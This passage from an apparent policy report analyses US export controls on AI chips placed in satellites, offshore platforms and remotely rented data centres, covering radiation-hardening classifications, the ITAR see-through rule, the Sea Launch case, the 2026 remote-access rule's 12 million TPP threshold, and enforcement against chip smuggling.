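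- It can take a total dose of 500,000 rads.
- It resists errors during a burst of radiation up to a rate of 500 million rads per second.
- It can take a neutron dose of 10¹⁴ neutrons per square centimetre.
- In geosynchronous orbit, it has at most 10⁻¹⁰ uncorrected errors per bit per day from heavy particles.
- It has at most 10⁻¹⁰ uncorrected errors per chip when 10⁷ high-energy protons hit each square centimetre.

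The second and third conditions matter mainly in or near a nuclear explosion, and companies don't usually design commercial satellites for that. The fourth is also demanding. The H100 has a 50-megabyte cache, or 400 million bits, so the limit would allow about one cache error every 25 days.

Paragraph .e has lower thresholds than .d, and a chip can meet them in either of two ways. It can tolerate a total radiation dose of 100,000 to 500,000 rads and be immune to destructive effects from single particles up to a linear energy transfer of 80 MeV·cm²/mg. Or it can tolerate a total dose of at least 500,000 rads without meeting all the other conditions in .d.

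Ordinary AI chips seem to fall far below these levels. In 2025 Google tested one of its Trillium AI chips in a proton beam for Project Suncatcher. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, but Google saw no permanent failures from the accumulated dose up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose it tested. That is 15 percent of the lowest threshold in .e, which is 100,000 rads. Google expected a shielded chip to absorb about 750 rads in five years in orbit.

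Shielding a chip, for example by putting an H100 in a thick aluminium box, does not change its classification. The thresholds are based on how much radiation the chip itself can withstand, and shielding only reduces the dose that reaches it.

A tougher commercial chip might pass 100,000 rads by luck, but that alone would not put it in paragraph .e. The chip must also be specially designed for spacecraft, and someone must have "rated, certified, or otherwise specified or described" it as meeting the thresholds. The word "described" could conceivably include a customer's published test results. Companies had raised a similar worry about the term "space-qualified", and in 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a successful test affects only the unit tested. By the same logic, one customer's good result should not reclassify the whole product line. Paragraph .e would be much more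 likely to apply if Nvidia designed a chip for satellites and printed the required figures on its data sheet.

A chip that did meet the conditions in .d or .e would be classified there even if its TPP exceeded the limit in 3A090. Chips under paragraph .d need a licence or licence exception for export to most countries, including allies. Paragraph .e has lighter requirements for allies, and the headquarters test does not cover .e or .x. A more radiation-tolerant chip could therefore be easier to sell to a Chinese-owned company in Tokyo than a less tolerant one, which makes no sense as policy. A custom chip made for a military satellite and not in normal commercial use falls under the munitions list, whatever its radiation tolerance.

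### American parts in foreign satellites

The ITAR can apply to a foreign product however small its share of American content. If a French company builds one part from the munitions list into its satellite, the part normally remains under the ITAR, and the company needs State Department permission to send the satellite abroad. Lawyers call this the see-through rule. The exception for civil satellites with military parts is clearest for satellites that were already under the EAR, so a foreign builder might not be able to rely on it.

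Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising "ITAR-free" satellites. In 2007 a Chinese rocket launched Chinasat 6B, which Thales Alenia Space had built in Europe, supposedly without ITAR parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges over unlicensed exports of electronics. Thales Alenia had bought some of Aeroflex's parts believing they were outside the ITAR, and blamed its American suppliers for the mistake.

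The EAR are less strict, except for China and the other embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. An American part under 9A515 usually counts towards the 25 percent threshold described earlier, but for a D:5 country any amount brings a foreign-made item under the EAR. When a commenter asked BIS to allow 25 percent for China as well, BIS replied in 2014 that the 2013 law did not permit it, and that it would have kept the zero threshold anyway.

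A cheap part can therefore matter more than an AI chip. If a French satellite contains one small American thruster, launching it from China requires a US licence. A lawfully obtained H100 in the same satellite counts only towards the ordinary threshold, and its share of the satellite's value will usually be too small to push the satellite over it.

### The ban on satellites for China

The 2013 law prohibits exporting civil satellites and related items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. It also prohibits launching them in those countries or on rockets that their governments or companies own, operate or make. China has launched rockets from ships since 2019, but an American satellite could not fly on one of those rockets, even if the ship launched it from international waters.

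The President can waive the ban in the national interest. An older law, passed after the Tiananmen Square killings, separately requires a presidential decision before an American satellite can fly on a Chinese rocket. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton approved several launches in the 1990s.

BIS implements the 2013 ban through its policy of denial. One commenter objected that this treated commercial satellites more harshly than some military goods under the EAR, for which BIS had a policy of case-by-case review. BIS answered that Congress had left it no choice.

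The ban covers satellites and the related items that came off the munitions list. Commercial AI chips were never on that list, so the ban doesn't prevent a Chinese satellite builder from applying for H200s under the January 2026 policy. Officials would presumably examine possible military uses closely, but the 2013 law doesn't require them to refuse. A complete American satellite with the same chips would still need a presidential waiver.

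### The October 2024 rules and what became of them

The government has been revising its space export rules since 2018, when a presidential directive ordered a review, according to Akin's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls*. It asked for comments in 2019 but did little with them until a White House space council met in December 2023. It then published a package of four rules on 23 October 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024).

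| Rule | Main changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BIS final rule | No licence to send certain sensing and servicing satellites to Australia, Canada or the UK | In force since October 2024 |
| BIS interim final rule | Lighter controls on most spacecraft parts, clearer treatment of commercial space stations | In force since October 2024 |
| BIS proposed rule | A licence exception for commercial space activities, and entries for goods leaving the munitions list | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
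| State Department proposed rule | New limits and definitions for rockets and satellites, and three exemptions | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

The final rule was a small step. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected it to reduce licence applications by 90 a year, and had refused no such applications for the three countries in the previous five years.

The interim rule helped ordinary suppliers more. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved dozens of minor parts, such as public address systems, to a paragraph that requires a licence for only a few countries, including China and Russia. The rule also let American companies share certain spacecraft technology when they help write international technical standards. The same rule added the 2024 note on platforms in international waters.

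The proposed Commercial Space Activities exception would cover official space agency programmes, space tourism and research. It was still a proposal in February 2026, according to Mannino and Perry, who question whether it will be broad enough for real missions. An experimental computing satellite might qualify as research, but a commercial data centre probably would not. Even if one did, exporters could not use the exception to send loose chips to the United Arab Emirates or other countries in the restricted groups unless BIS added it to the short list of exceptions allowed for covered chips.

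The State Department's proposal could matter more for satellites with AI chips, because it would define "real-time" and "hosted payload". Defining "real-time" would help companies judge when onboard tracking software brings a satellite under the ITAR. The department did adopt a separate exemption in December 2025 for much of US defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom.

Companies criticised the State Department's draft for setting limits that ignored what foreign competitors already sell. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, writes in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* that this competition has become fiercer since 2024, partly because foreign companies still use "ITAR-free" as a selling point. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

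The next deadline for the two departments is 18 December 2026. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which the White House issued on 20 August, gave them 120 days to update their export controls "as appropriate". The updates are meant to help American companies export "space transportation-related capabilities" to allies. That term clearly covers rockets but may not cover computing satellites, so the departments could meet the deadline without finishing the 2024 proposals on satellites.

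### Sea Launch

The most instructive offshore case under the ITAR is Sea Launch, which sent satellites into orbit from the Pacific between 1999 and 2014. Boeing owned 40 percent of the company, Russia's Energia 25 percent and the Norwegian shipbuilder Kvaerner 20 percent. The Ukrainian companies Yuzhnoye and Yuzhmash held the remaining 15 percent.

The Ukrainians built the rocket's first two stages and Energia built the third. Boeing made the nose cone and fitted the satellites to the rocket. Kvaerner supplied a command ship and the launch platform, a converted oil rig called Odyssey. Both vessels flew the Liberian flag and sailed from Long Beach, California, to a point in international waters on the equator, where the Earth's rotation most helps a rocket reach geostationary orbit.

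The company needed several American approvals even though foreigners owned most of its shares and it launched from a Liberian platform on the high seas. The Federal Aviation Administration licensed the launches because the space launch statute covers American companies anywhere, and foreign companies under American control when they launch from international waters. American satellites needed export licences before they could be loaded onto the platform. The Russian and Ukrainian rocket stages needed State Department permission to pass through Long Beach.

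Boeing also needed technical assistance agreements. These contracts, which require State Department approval, set out what information and help an American company may give its foreign partners. In the summer of 1998 the department suspended Boeing's work with its partners, alleging that the company had given them technical data and assistance without the necessary approval. That autumn Boeing agreed to a $10 million settlement, including $2.5 million to improve its compliance. The department let the work resume, and the first rocket flew on 27 March 1999.

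The State Department could act without boarding the platform or asking Liberia for help. Under the ITAR, giving controlled technical data to a foreigner is an export wherever the conversation takes place, and helping a foreigner with a rocket is a defence service. A Boeing engineer needed the same approval to explain a design in Seattle, in a Norwegian shipyard or on deck at the equator. The financial penalty can't have mattered much to a company with sales of $56 billion that year. The suspension probably hurt more, since Boeing and its partners could not finish their first rocket without exchanging data.

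The same approach would be less effective against a floating data centre. An American who helps a foreign company run commercial AI servers is not normally providing a defence service, and the EAR's limits on what US persons may do cover only a few activities. The technology for designing and making covered chips is controlled, but an operator doesn't need that technology to run the chips. The US government would have more influence through replacement chips and controlled software, because the operator would have to keep buying them.

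Under the 2024 note, a spare part for the Odyssey under its original ownership would count as going to all four owners' countries, including Russia. But Sea Launch went bankrupt in 2009, and Energia took control the following year. A Russian airline group later bought both vessels and moved them to Russia's Pacific coast in 2020. By then there was no American partner whose agreements the State Department could suspend.

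## Renting computing power remotely

A company in Shanghai that can't get a licence to buy covered chips can try to rent them instead. It sends its code and data to someone else's data centre over the internet and gets the results back. For years the EAR did not treat this as an export, wherever the chips were. Renting matters even more in orbit than on land, because all of a satellite's customers have to use its chips remotely.

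Since 19 November 2026, section 744.24 of the EAR has required a licence to supply covered chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Two satellites carrying Nvidia's new orbital server could be enough to exceed the threshold.

### Why renting was not an export

The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out a computer doesn't send its customer any of these. BIS took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how its rules apply), concluding that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

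If a customer in Beijing rents a server in Frankfurt to train a model, the customer sends its own code and data and receives the trained model. The server stays in Frankfurt under its owner's control, so no chip goes to China.

BIS treated hosted software much the same way. A company could put a commercial or dual-use program on a US server and let foreigners run it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

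A Chinese company on the Entity List could often rent computing power on chips it could not buy, because the list restricts the supply of items, not remote access to them. A data centre operator in Frankfurt renting out that power still needed any licence required to get its chips there. American companies also could not knowingly support the weapons and military intelligence activities that section 744.6 covers.

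Under the launch exclusion and these opinions, an American satellite operator could have launched its own covered chips from Florida and then rented all of them to Chinese customers without exporting anything.

### Attempts to control remote access

BIS asked for public comments on the problem in its October 2023 chip rule, and first made a substantial attempt to address it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule added a "red flag" for companies that rent out computing infrastructure when they train advanced AI models, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

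The red flag was connected to the rule's new control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights trained on a rented chip in Frankfurt can be sent to Beijing as a file while the chip stays where it is. BIS could therefore treat sending certain weights abroad as an export, even though it did not treat the rental as one.

The Diffusion Rule also required some chip buyers to sign a certification that extended to the computing services they sold. If the chips in a planned shipment had a combined TPP above 253 million, BIS had to receive the certification before the first delivery, according to a summary on JD Supra. That threshold is equivalent to about 16,000 H100s.

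Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS issued new guidance on AI chips on 13 May 2025, when it announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. In one document, BIS warned that chip exporters and cloud providers might need a licence if they knew that a model trained for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These end-use controls already existed, so a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot could still rent chips abroad.

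The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on H200s addressed remote access only by requiring Chinese buyers to screen their customers as a condition of their licences. That requirement bound only companies that bought chips under such a licence, and a customer renting chips in Malaysia did not need a licence.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access, through the internet or cloud services, to items subject to the EAR. Republican senators David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons backed a Senate version, S. 3519. After the House vote the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature, according to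 Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

The bill would make more difference at sea and in orbit than on land, because BIS would no longer have to show that an export, reexport or transfer (in-country) had taken place. It would only need to show that the chip was subject to the EAR and that a foreigner was using it over a network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as also covering foreign access to computers in the United States. The paper also calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

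Section 744.24 requires a licence to supply the chips, or to change their use, when somebody knows that a Chinese company will have remote access to them. It does not require one for the remote access itself, probably because BIS issued its November rule under the 2018 export control law, which the bill was meant to widen.

### What section 744.24 covers

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in government documents. The Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without the usual advance notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place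 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Public attention at the time was on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

The control covers chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, other products containing powerful chips under related entries, and associated software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the control exempts high-bandwidth memory, which 3A090 also covers.

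This list may not cover some satellite hardware. If Kyber Galaxy falls under the entry for spacecraft parts, 9A515.x, it isn't on the list, and neither is a complete American satellite under 9A515. BIS would probably argue that the chips inside are still covered, although it normally classifies an assembled machine as a whole. Most exports of complete satellites need a licence or licence exception anyway, which limits the problem.

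A supplier needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide the computing power in question. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether people in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them.

A new data centre often orders its chips before it has signed up most of its customers, so the supplier may not know who will use them. The supplier would have a harder time claiming ignorance if the data centre's loan depended on a ten-year contract with a company in Hangzhou.

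**The customer.** The control applies when the customer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This is the same headquarters test that already applies to buyers of covered chips. A Shanghai group's subsidiary in Tokyo therefore counts as a Chinese customer, and the data centre can be in any country. (Johnson describes the control as covering data centres in embargoed countries, but the Federal Register text refers to data centers "wherever located".)

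The access can be "direct or indirect", and the data centre can provide the computing power "to or for" the customer. If a reseller in Dubai rents chips on a barge and sublets them to a company in Shanghai, the company has indirect access. The word "for" probably also covers an operator that trains a model on the customer's behalf and delivers only the finished weights.

If Chinese founders have moved their company to Singapore and it has no parent in China, it falls outside the test, but the supplier still has to look into its ownership. Chinese ownership alone would not create a licence requirement under the test, but it could be a sign that the company's real headquarters are still in China.

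The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is valuable to Chinese retailers and social media companies with many foreign users.

Remote rental will also be difficult to police. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and an operator may not be able to tell which task is running without inspecting the customer's work. Telling them apart would be especially hard for a satellite operator that sells encrypted, private computing.

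BIS will consider each licence application case by case. This is more generous than its policy for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. If a Shanghai company wants to buy 1,000 H200s for its own data centre in Norway, officials start from a presumption of denial. They don't if a Norwegian company wants to buy the same chips and rent them to the Shanghai company. One justification for the difference is that the Norwegian company can cut off the Shanghai company's access, whereas nobody can easily take back chips that the Shanghai company owns.

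A separate licence requirement covers the supply of chips to Malaysia, Singapore and the other three newly listed countries. It can apply even if a data centre has no Chinese customers.

### Data centres that already have their chips

The control also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it obtained lawfully. If it starts providing Chinese companies with more computing power than is permitted, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original export.

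A data centre in Oslo makes a transfer (in-country) if it replaces a Norwegian tenant with a Chinese one. The same change on a drifting platform or a satellite does not happen within a foreign country, so it is less clear that the control applies.

A company also cannot avoid the control by putting the chips inside a much more valuable foreign product, because the de minimis thresholds do not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster compares this to a "see-through" rule, like the one in the ITAR for American parts in foreign satellites.

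Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The rule also has a 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way.

The wording of that threat is odd because BIS would normally call providing a service without a required licence a violation and impose a penalty. But if the chips and the tenant were both in place before November, the operator may not have made any new export, reexport or transfer. BIS may have threatened the operator's future supply of chips because its legal power over the existing service is uncertain. The threat should work on a company that wants to buy next year's chips, but it would have little effect on the owner of a satellite that will burn up in five years and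 never need a replacement part.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The control applies only above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. For the H100 or H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 of these chips to a Chinese customer without exceeding the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for newer chips. It excludes the central processors and other parts of each server, which add very little to the total.

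| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Servers or racks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of 8 chips |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 | 72 servers of 8 chips |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in the GB200 rack | about 40,000 | about 300 | 5 racks of 72 chips |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 86 | 2 racks of 72 chips |

One full rack of Rubin chips has a total TPP of about 10.1 million, or 84 percent of the threshold. This is based on Nvidia's figure of 35,000 trillion operations per second for training. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion for running finished models, a figure that relies on compressing data inside the chip. If BIS used the higher figure, each chip's TPP would be 200,000 and a rack's would be 14.4 million, which is over the threshold. BIS already disregards the sparsity shortcut when it calculates TPP, and Nvidia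 would presumably want it to disregard this compression too.

At 1.3 kilowatts each, 758 H200s need just under one megawatt. A barge like the seven-megawatt one at Stockton could power about seven times that many. The converted ship that Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics are planning would have at least 20 megawatts, enough for about 15,000 H200s. Its operator could rent only 5 percent of that capacity to a Chinese company before exceeding the threshold.

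TPP measures how fast chips can work, so on its face the threshold doesn't depend on how long a company rents them. Renting 800 H200s would exceed it whether the rental lasted one afternoon or five years, while renting 700 permanently would not.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries. If an operator rents 400 H200s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither exceeds the threshold but together they do, so a careful operator would add them up.

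### Whether a ship or a satellite is a data centre

The control applies to data centres, so its effect at sea and in orbit depends on whether that term covers a ship or a satellite. The rule's official summary doesn't mention either.

A converted ship with thousands of servers, a power supply and paying customers is a data centre in any ordinary sense, and the words "wherever located" make it hard to argue that being afloat changes that. BIS writes elsewhere of "overseas" and "foreign" data centres, and its press release refers to data centres "in third countries". The press release seems a weak basis for arguing that a ship in the middle of the Pacific is exempt because it isn't in a third country, since the release explains why BIS issued the rule and does not define its scope.

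The case for satellites is slightly weaker because people usually think of a data centre as a building. But SpaceX and Nvidia describe their projects as orbital data centres, and the satellites would do the same work for the same kinds of customer. The term would be harder to apply to an Earth-observation satellite that uses one AI chip to discard cloudy pictures, since its computer serves the satellite and not outside customers.

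The rule's purpose supports a broad reading. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from using the cloud to rent chips they can't import, and a customer in Shanghai may not know whether its work is running in Norway or in orbit. A court would still have to start with the definitions in the regulations. BIS could settle the matter by stating that the term includes vessels, platforms and spacecraft.

### Satellites joined by laser links

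An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among connected sites, because the control adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected by a network, which can consist of digital links, so that they can "share resources", divide work, keep copies of the same data and operate "as a unified whole". A laser beam carrying data between two satellites is a digital link, so whether the satellites count as linked data centers depends on what they use it for.

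Satellites in a constellation are not linked in this sense if each does its own work and sends the results straight to the ground, even if they have the same owner. If they also use lasers to pass each other's results to a ground station, they share a communications network but not their computing. That probably isn't enough to make them linked, although "share resources" is broad enough to leave some doubt.

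In a constellation that works as one cloud service, by contrast, the control software might send each job to whichever satellite has spare power and cool chips, and keep copies of the same model on all of them. The satellites would then be sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A commercial operator has good reason to build its system this way, because a satellite at the altitudes SpaceX plans crosses a user's sky in 10 to 20 minutes. During a long job, either another satellite must take over or the first must send its results through neighbouring satellites.

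How many satellites would exceed the threshold depends on how many chips each one carries. Kyber Galaxy is about a third of the size of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, which could mean that it packs all 72 chips into a smaller space or that it holds about a third as many. Assuming one Kyber Galaxy per satellite:

- **72 chips each:** one satellite has a TPP of 10.1 million and two have 20.2 million, so two exceed the threshold.
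- **24 chips each:** one satellite has 3.4 million, three have 10.1 million and four have 13.4 million, so four exceed it.

The answer is therefore between two and four satellites. With Nvidia's higher figure for running finished models, a single 72-chip satellite would be enough.

Google's Project Suncatcher would use less powerful chips in very closely linked satellites. Its published example is a cluster of 81 satellites flying within about a kilometre of one another. Google's Trillium chip has a TPP of about 14,700, so the cluster would exceed the threshold if each satellite carried 11 of them. It would take 758 satellites like Starcloud's first, which carries a single H100, to exceed the same threshold.

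These figures measure the satellites' computing power, but the threshold applies to how much of it Chinese companies can use. Even if Starmind grew to a million satellites, its owner could rent Chinese companies the equivalent of only one 72-chip rack without exceeding the threshold. Almost any large computing contract would exceed that amount.

The operator would then have to decide how to count a customer's share of the pooled chips. It could count only the chips it reserves for the customer. But if the customer's jobs can run on any satellite, BIS might argue that the customer has access to every chip in the pool, even if it uses only a few at a time. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest. In a constellation, this could mean assigning those customers to particular satellites and preventing those satellites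 from sharing work with the others. The lasers linking the satellites could still carry data.

An operator could also create a linked data centre by accident. A software update could let 20 satellites that worked separately at launch share jobs, without anyone shipping a chip. The test could also treat a satellite and a data centre in Texas that shared its work as one data centre, or do the same for a group of wave-powered platforms in the Pacific. If each platform had 100 kilowatts for its servers, ten of them full of H200s would exceed the threshold.

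### Objections to the rule

Supporters think the rule closes an obvious gap. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it closes loopholes China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The companies that must comply with it have several objections.

BIS included statements in the rule about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". An operator could reply that it relied on the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, under which computing power was not subject to the EAR. Punishing a company for believing what BIS had told the industry for more than 15 years would be unfair.

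BIS has a possible answer, because those opinions concerned the service, not the delivery of the chips. If a supplier shipped 5,000 H100s to a new company in Malaysia, knowing that a Chinese group would control and use them all, the Chinese group might have been the real end user. The headquarters test would then have required a licence even under the old rules. This argument is strong for a data centre that a Chinese group set up through a front company, but weak for an established cloud company that also had Chinese customers. It also raises the question of why BIS needed a new rule if the old ones already covered so much.

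A cloud company may have thousands of customers, many of whom buy through resellers. To comply, it has to find out where each large customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, who is behind each reseller, and how much computing power each one can use. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) similarly expected the act to require closer checks on foreign customers and records of individual transactions. He noted that this would affect cloud providers and data centre operators as well as hardware makers.

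The threshold of 750 H100s limits the burden somewhat. Customers who rent more than that spend millions of dollars a year and usually negotiate a contract, so asking about their parent company adds only modest work. Resellers are harder to check, because one may combine orders from hundreds of small customers whose names the data centre operator never sees. The satellite industry often sells capacity through resellers in each country, so orbital operators may face this problem more often than most other operators.

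One complaint is that the threshold of 12 million TPP is too low and will become more restrictive every year. It equals 758 of Nvidia's H100s, announced in 2022, but only 86 of its Rubin chips. If TPP per chip keeps rising at that rate, the threshold could equal about ten chips in a few years, and a limit meant for large clusters would then apply to a single server.

Others might think the threshold is too high. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, but it suggests that a Chinese company could still train a capable model without exceeding the threshold.

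A customer renting 757 H100s could not train one of today's largest models. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10²⁶ operations of training, which would take those chips more than ten years at 40 percent of their peak speed. The threshold therefore seems reasonably well chosen for BIS's stated purpose of limiting the training and running of advanced models, though it will need regular revision.

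A larger weakness is that a customer can rent from several companies at once. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, but 20 unrelated operators could each rent a Chinese company 700 H200s. The company could use those chips to run a finished model or generate training data, because computers in different places can do that work with little communication between them. The chips would be poorly suited to a single training run, which needs fast connections among all of them. A supplier that knew about the whole arrangement might have reason to worry, but each operator would normally see only its own share.

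BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies focus on the threshold and how the rule adds up linked sites. Satellite operators have particular reason to ask how BIS will count a customer's share of a constellation, because they cannot change their satellites' hardware after launch.

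## Enforcing the rules when inspectors cannot reach the hardware

BIS can ask the Malaysian government to let an official count the 1,000 chips in a data centre in Johor. To count chips on a ship in mid-ocean, the official usually needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies, and nobody can visit a satellite. Where inspectors cannot go, BIS has to rely on checks before the chips leave land and on its influence over what the operator needs afterwards, such as spare parts and a connection to customers.

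### The record on land

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips even through places that inspectors can visit. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 140,000 chips would need about 180 megawatts, or two and a half times the capacity of the largest ship that Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics are considering.

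In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted the company's AI chips. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The largest known prosecution began in March 2026, when the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, as Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported. If an eight-chip server costs $350,000, that sum would buy about 57,000 chips.

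| Announced | Where | Scale | Outcome at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore | Servers worth about $390 million | Three men charged with fraud |
| November 2025 | Florida | 400 older Nvidia A100 chips, plus shipments that agents stopped | Four people charged |
| December 2025 | Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty |
| March 2026 | United States | $2.5 billion of servers and technology | Three people charged |

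Anyone who wilfully breaks the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also, without going to criminal court, impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and bar a company from dealing in US goods. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling its foreign-made hard drives to Huawei.

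Companies can also face penalties for ignoring what they should have noticed. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a July 2025 settlement of that size as the first based on a company's "awareness of a high probability" of a violation.

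BIS has few people to find such cases. In 2025, one export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the agency's budget to about $235 million for 2026, less than a tenth of the value of the goods in the largest smuggling case.

Even with more inspectors, BIS might struggle with a case like Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese games company two years earlier and had since bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's products. US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign that the chips had gone elsewhere.

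Even if Nvidia is right about that, the company could still have a problem, because the suspicion McQue reported concerns remote access. A chip looks the same whether the customer renting it is in Shanghai or Jakarta, so inspectors would need to see the contracts and network records as well as the racks.

### The sale, the declaration and customs

The seller is the first to check a customer. In May 2025 BIS published 11 warning signs for sellers of advanced chips and seven checks they should make, according to Morgan Lewis. One warning sign is that the seller cannot find out where the customer will install the chips. Another is that a data centre operator cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them. A third is that a company renting out computing power cannot confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China.

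Even an honest operator of a drifting platform would set off the first warning, because the platform has no address. A sensible seller would ask for the nearest equivalent, such as a ship's permanent identification number, flag, planned moorings and any charter, or a satellite's launch contract and planned orbit.

BIS also wants sellers to scrutinise data centres more closely if they have at least 10 megawatts of power for servers. The smallest version of the planned Japanese ship would have twice that. A satellite carrying one rack of Rubin chips would need a few hundred kilowatts at most, so a large constellation would reach the threshold only if the seller added up the power of its satellites.

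The buyer's signature on a standard form is not enough if other facts point to a violation, Morgan Lewis warns. Nvidia has started asking for more than a signature from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Before it allocates any chips, it wants to see who a neocloud's customers are and how much capacity each needs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can also take the chips back if the data centre is late.

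While its chips are scarce, Nvidia has an advantage over BIS because it can turn away a buyer it has doubts about without showing that a law applies. This matters most for a sale to the high seas, where the supplier might not need a licence.

Customs officers and BIS can then search export declarations for suspicious shipments. US Customs and Border Protection can hold a container, open it and seize its contents. In the Texas case, the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

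American customs officers can inspect only goods that pass through the United States, so they never see a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a shipyard in Korea. BIS then depends on the exporter's records and on Taiwanese and Korean officials. Some other governments have begun to do more. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice before anyone exports or tranships advanced AI chips of US origin. Malaysian officials could therefore ask questions before a barge carrying servers left Johor for the open sea.

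### The shipyard and the satellite factory

For most floating data centres, the yard or quay where workers install the racks is the last convenient place to count them. Yards in China, South Korea and Japan build most of the world's large ships. A BIS officer could inspect racks at a Korean yard if the Korean government agreed. But the operator may fit the servers later, in another country, so an inspection when the ship leaves the yard could find none.

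Satellites from American companies are easier to inspect at this stage because they are on American soil. BIS agents can demand documents, question staff and, with a warrant, search the factory. An inspector could record each chip's serial number before engineers close the satellite, since nobody will be able to read the numbers after launch. But the EAR do not require such an inventory, and the launch itself needs no export licence, so BIS cannot require the inventory as a licence condition.

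### Checks on buyers abroad

In an end-use check, a US official visits a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to see whether the company is genuine and still has the goods. BIS completes more than a thousand of these checks in a typical year, across all the products it controls.

The host government has to allow the visit. In China, Commerce Ministry officials arrange and attend it. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to discourage foreign governments from stalling. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the buyer to its Unverified List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions for companies on that list. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

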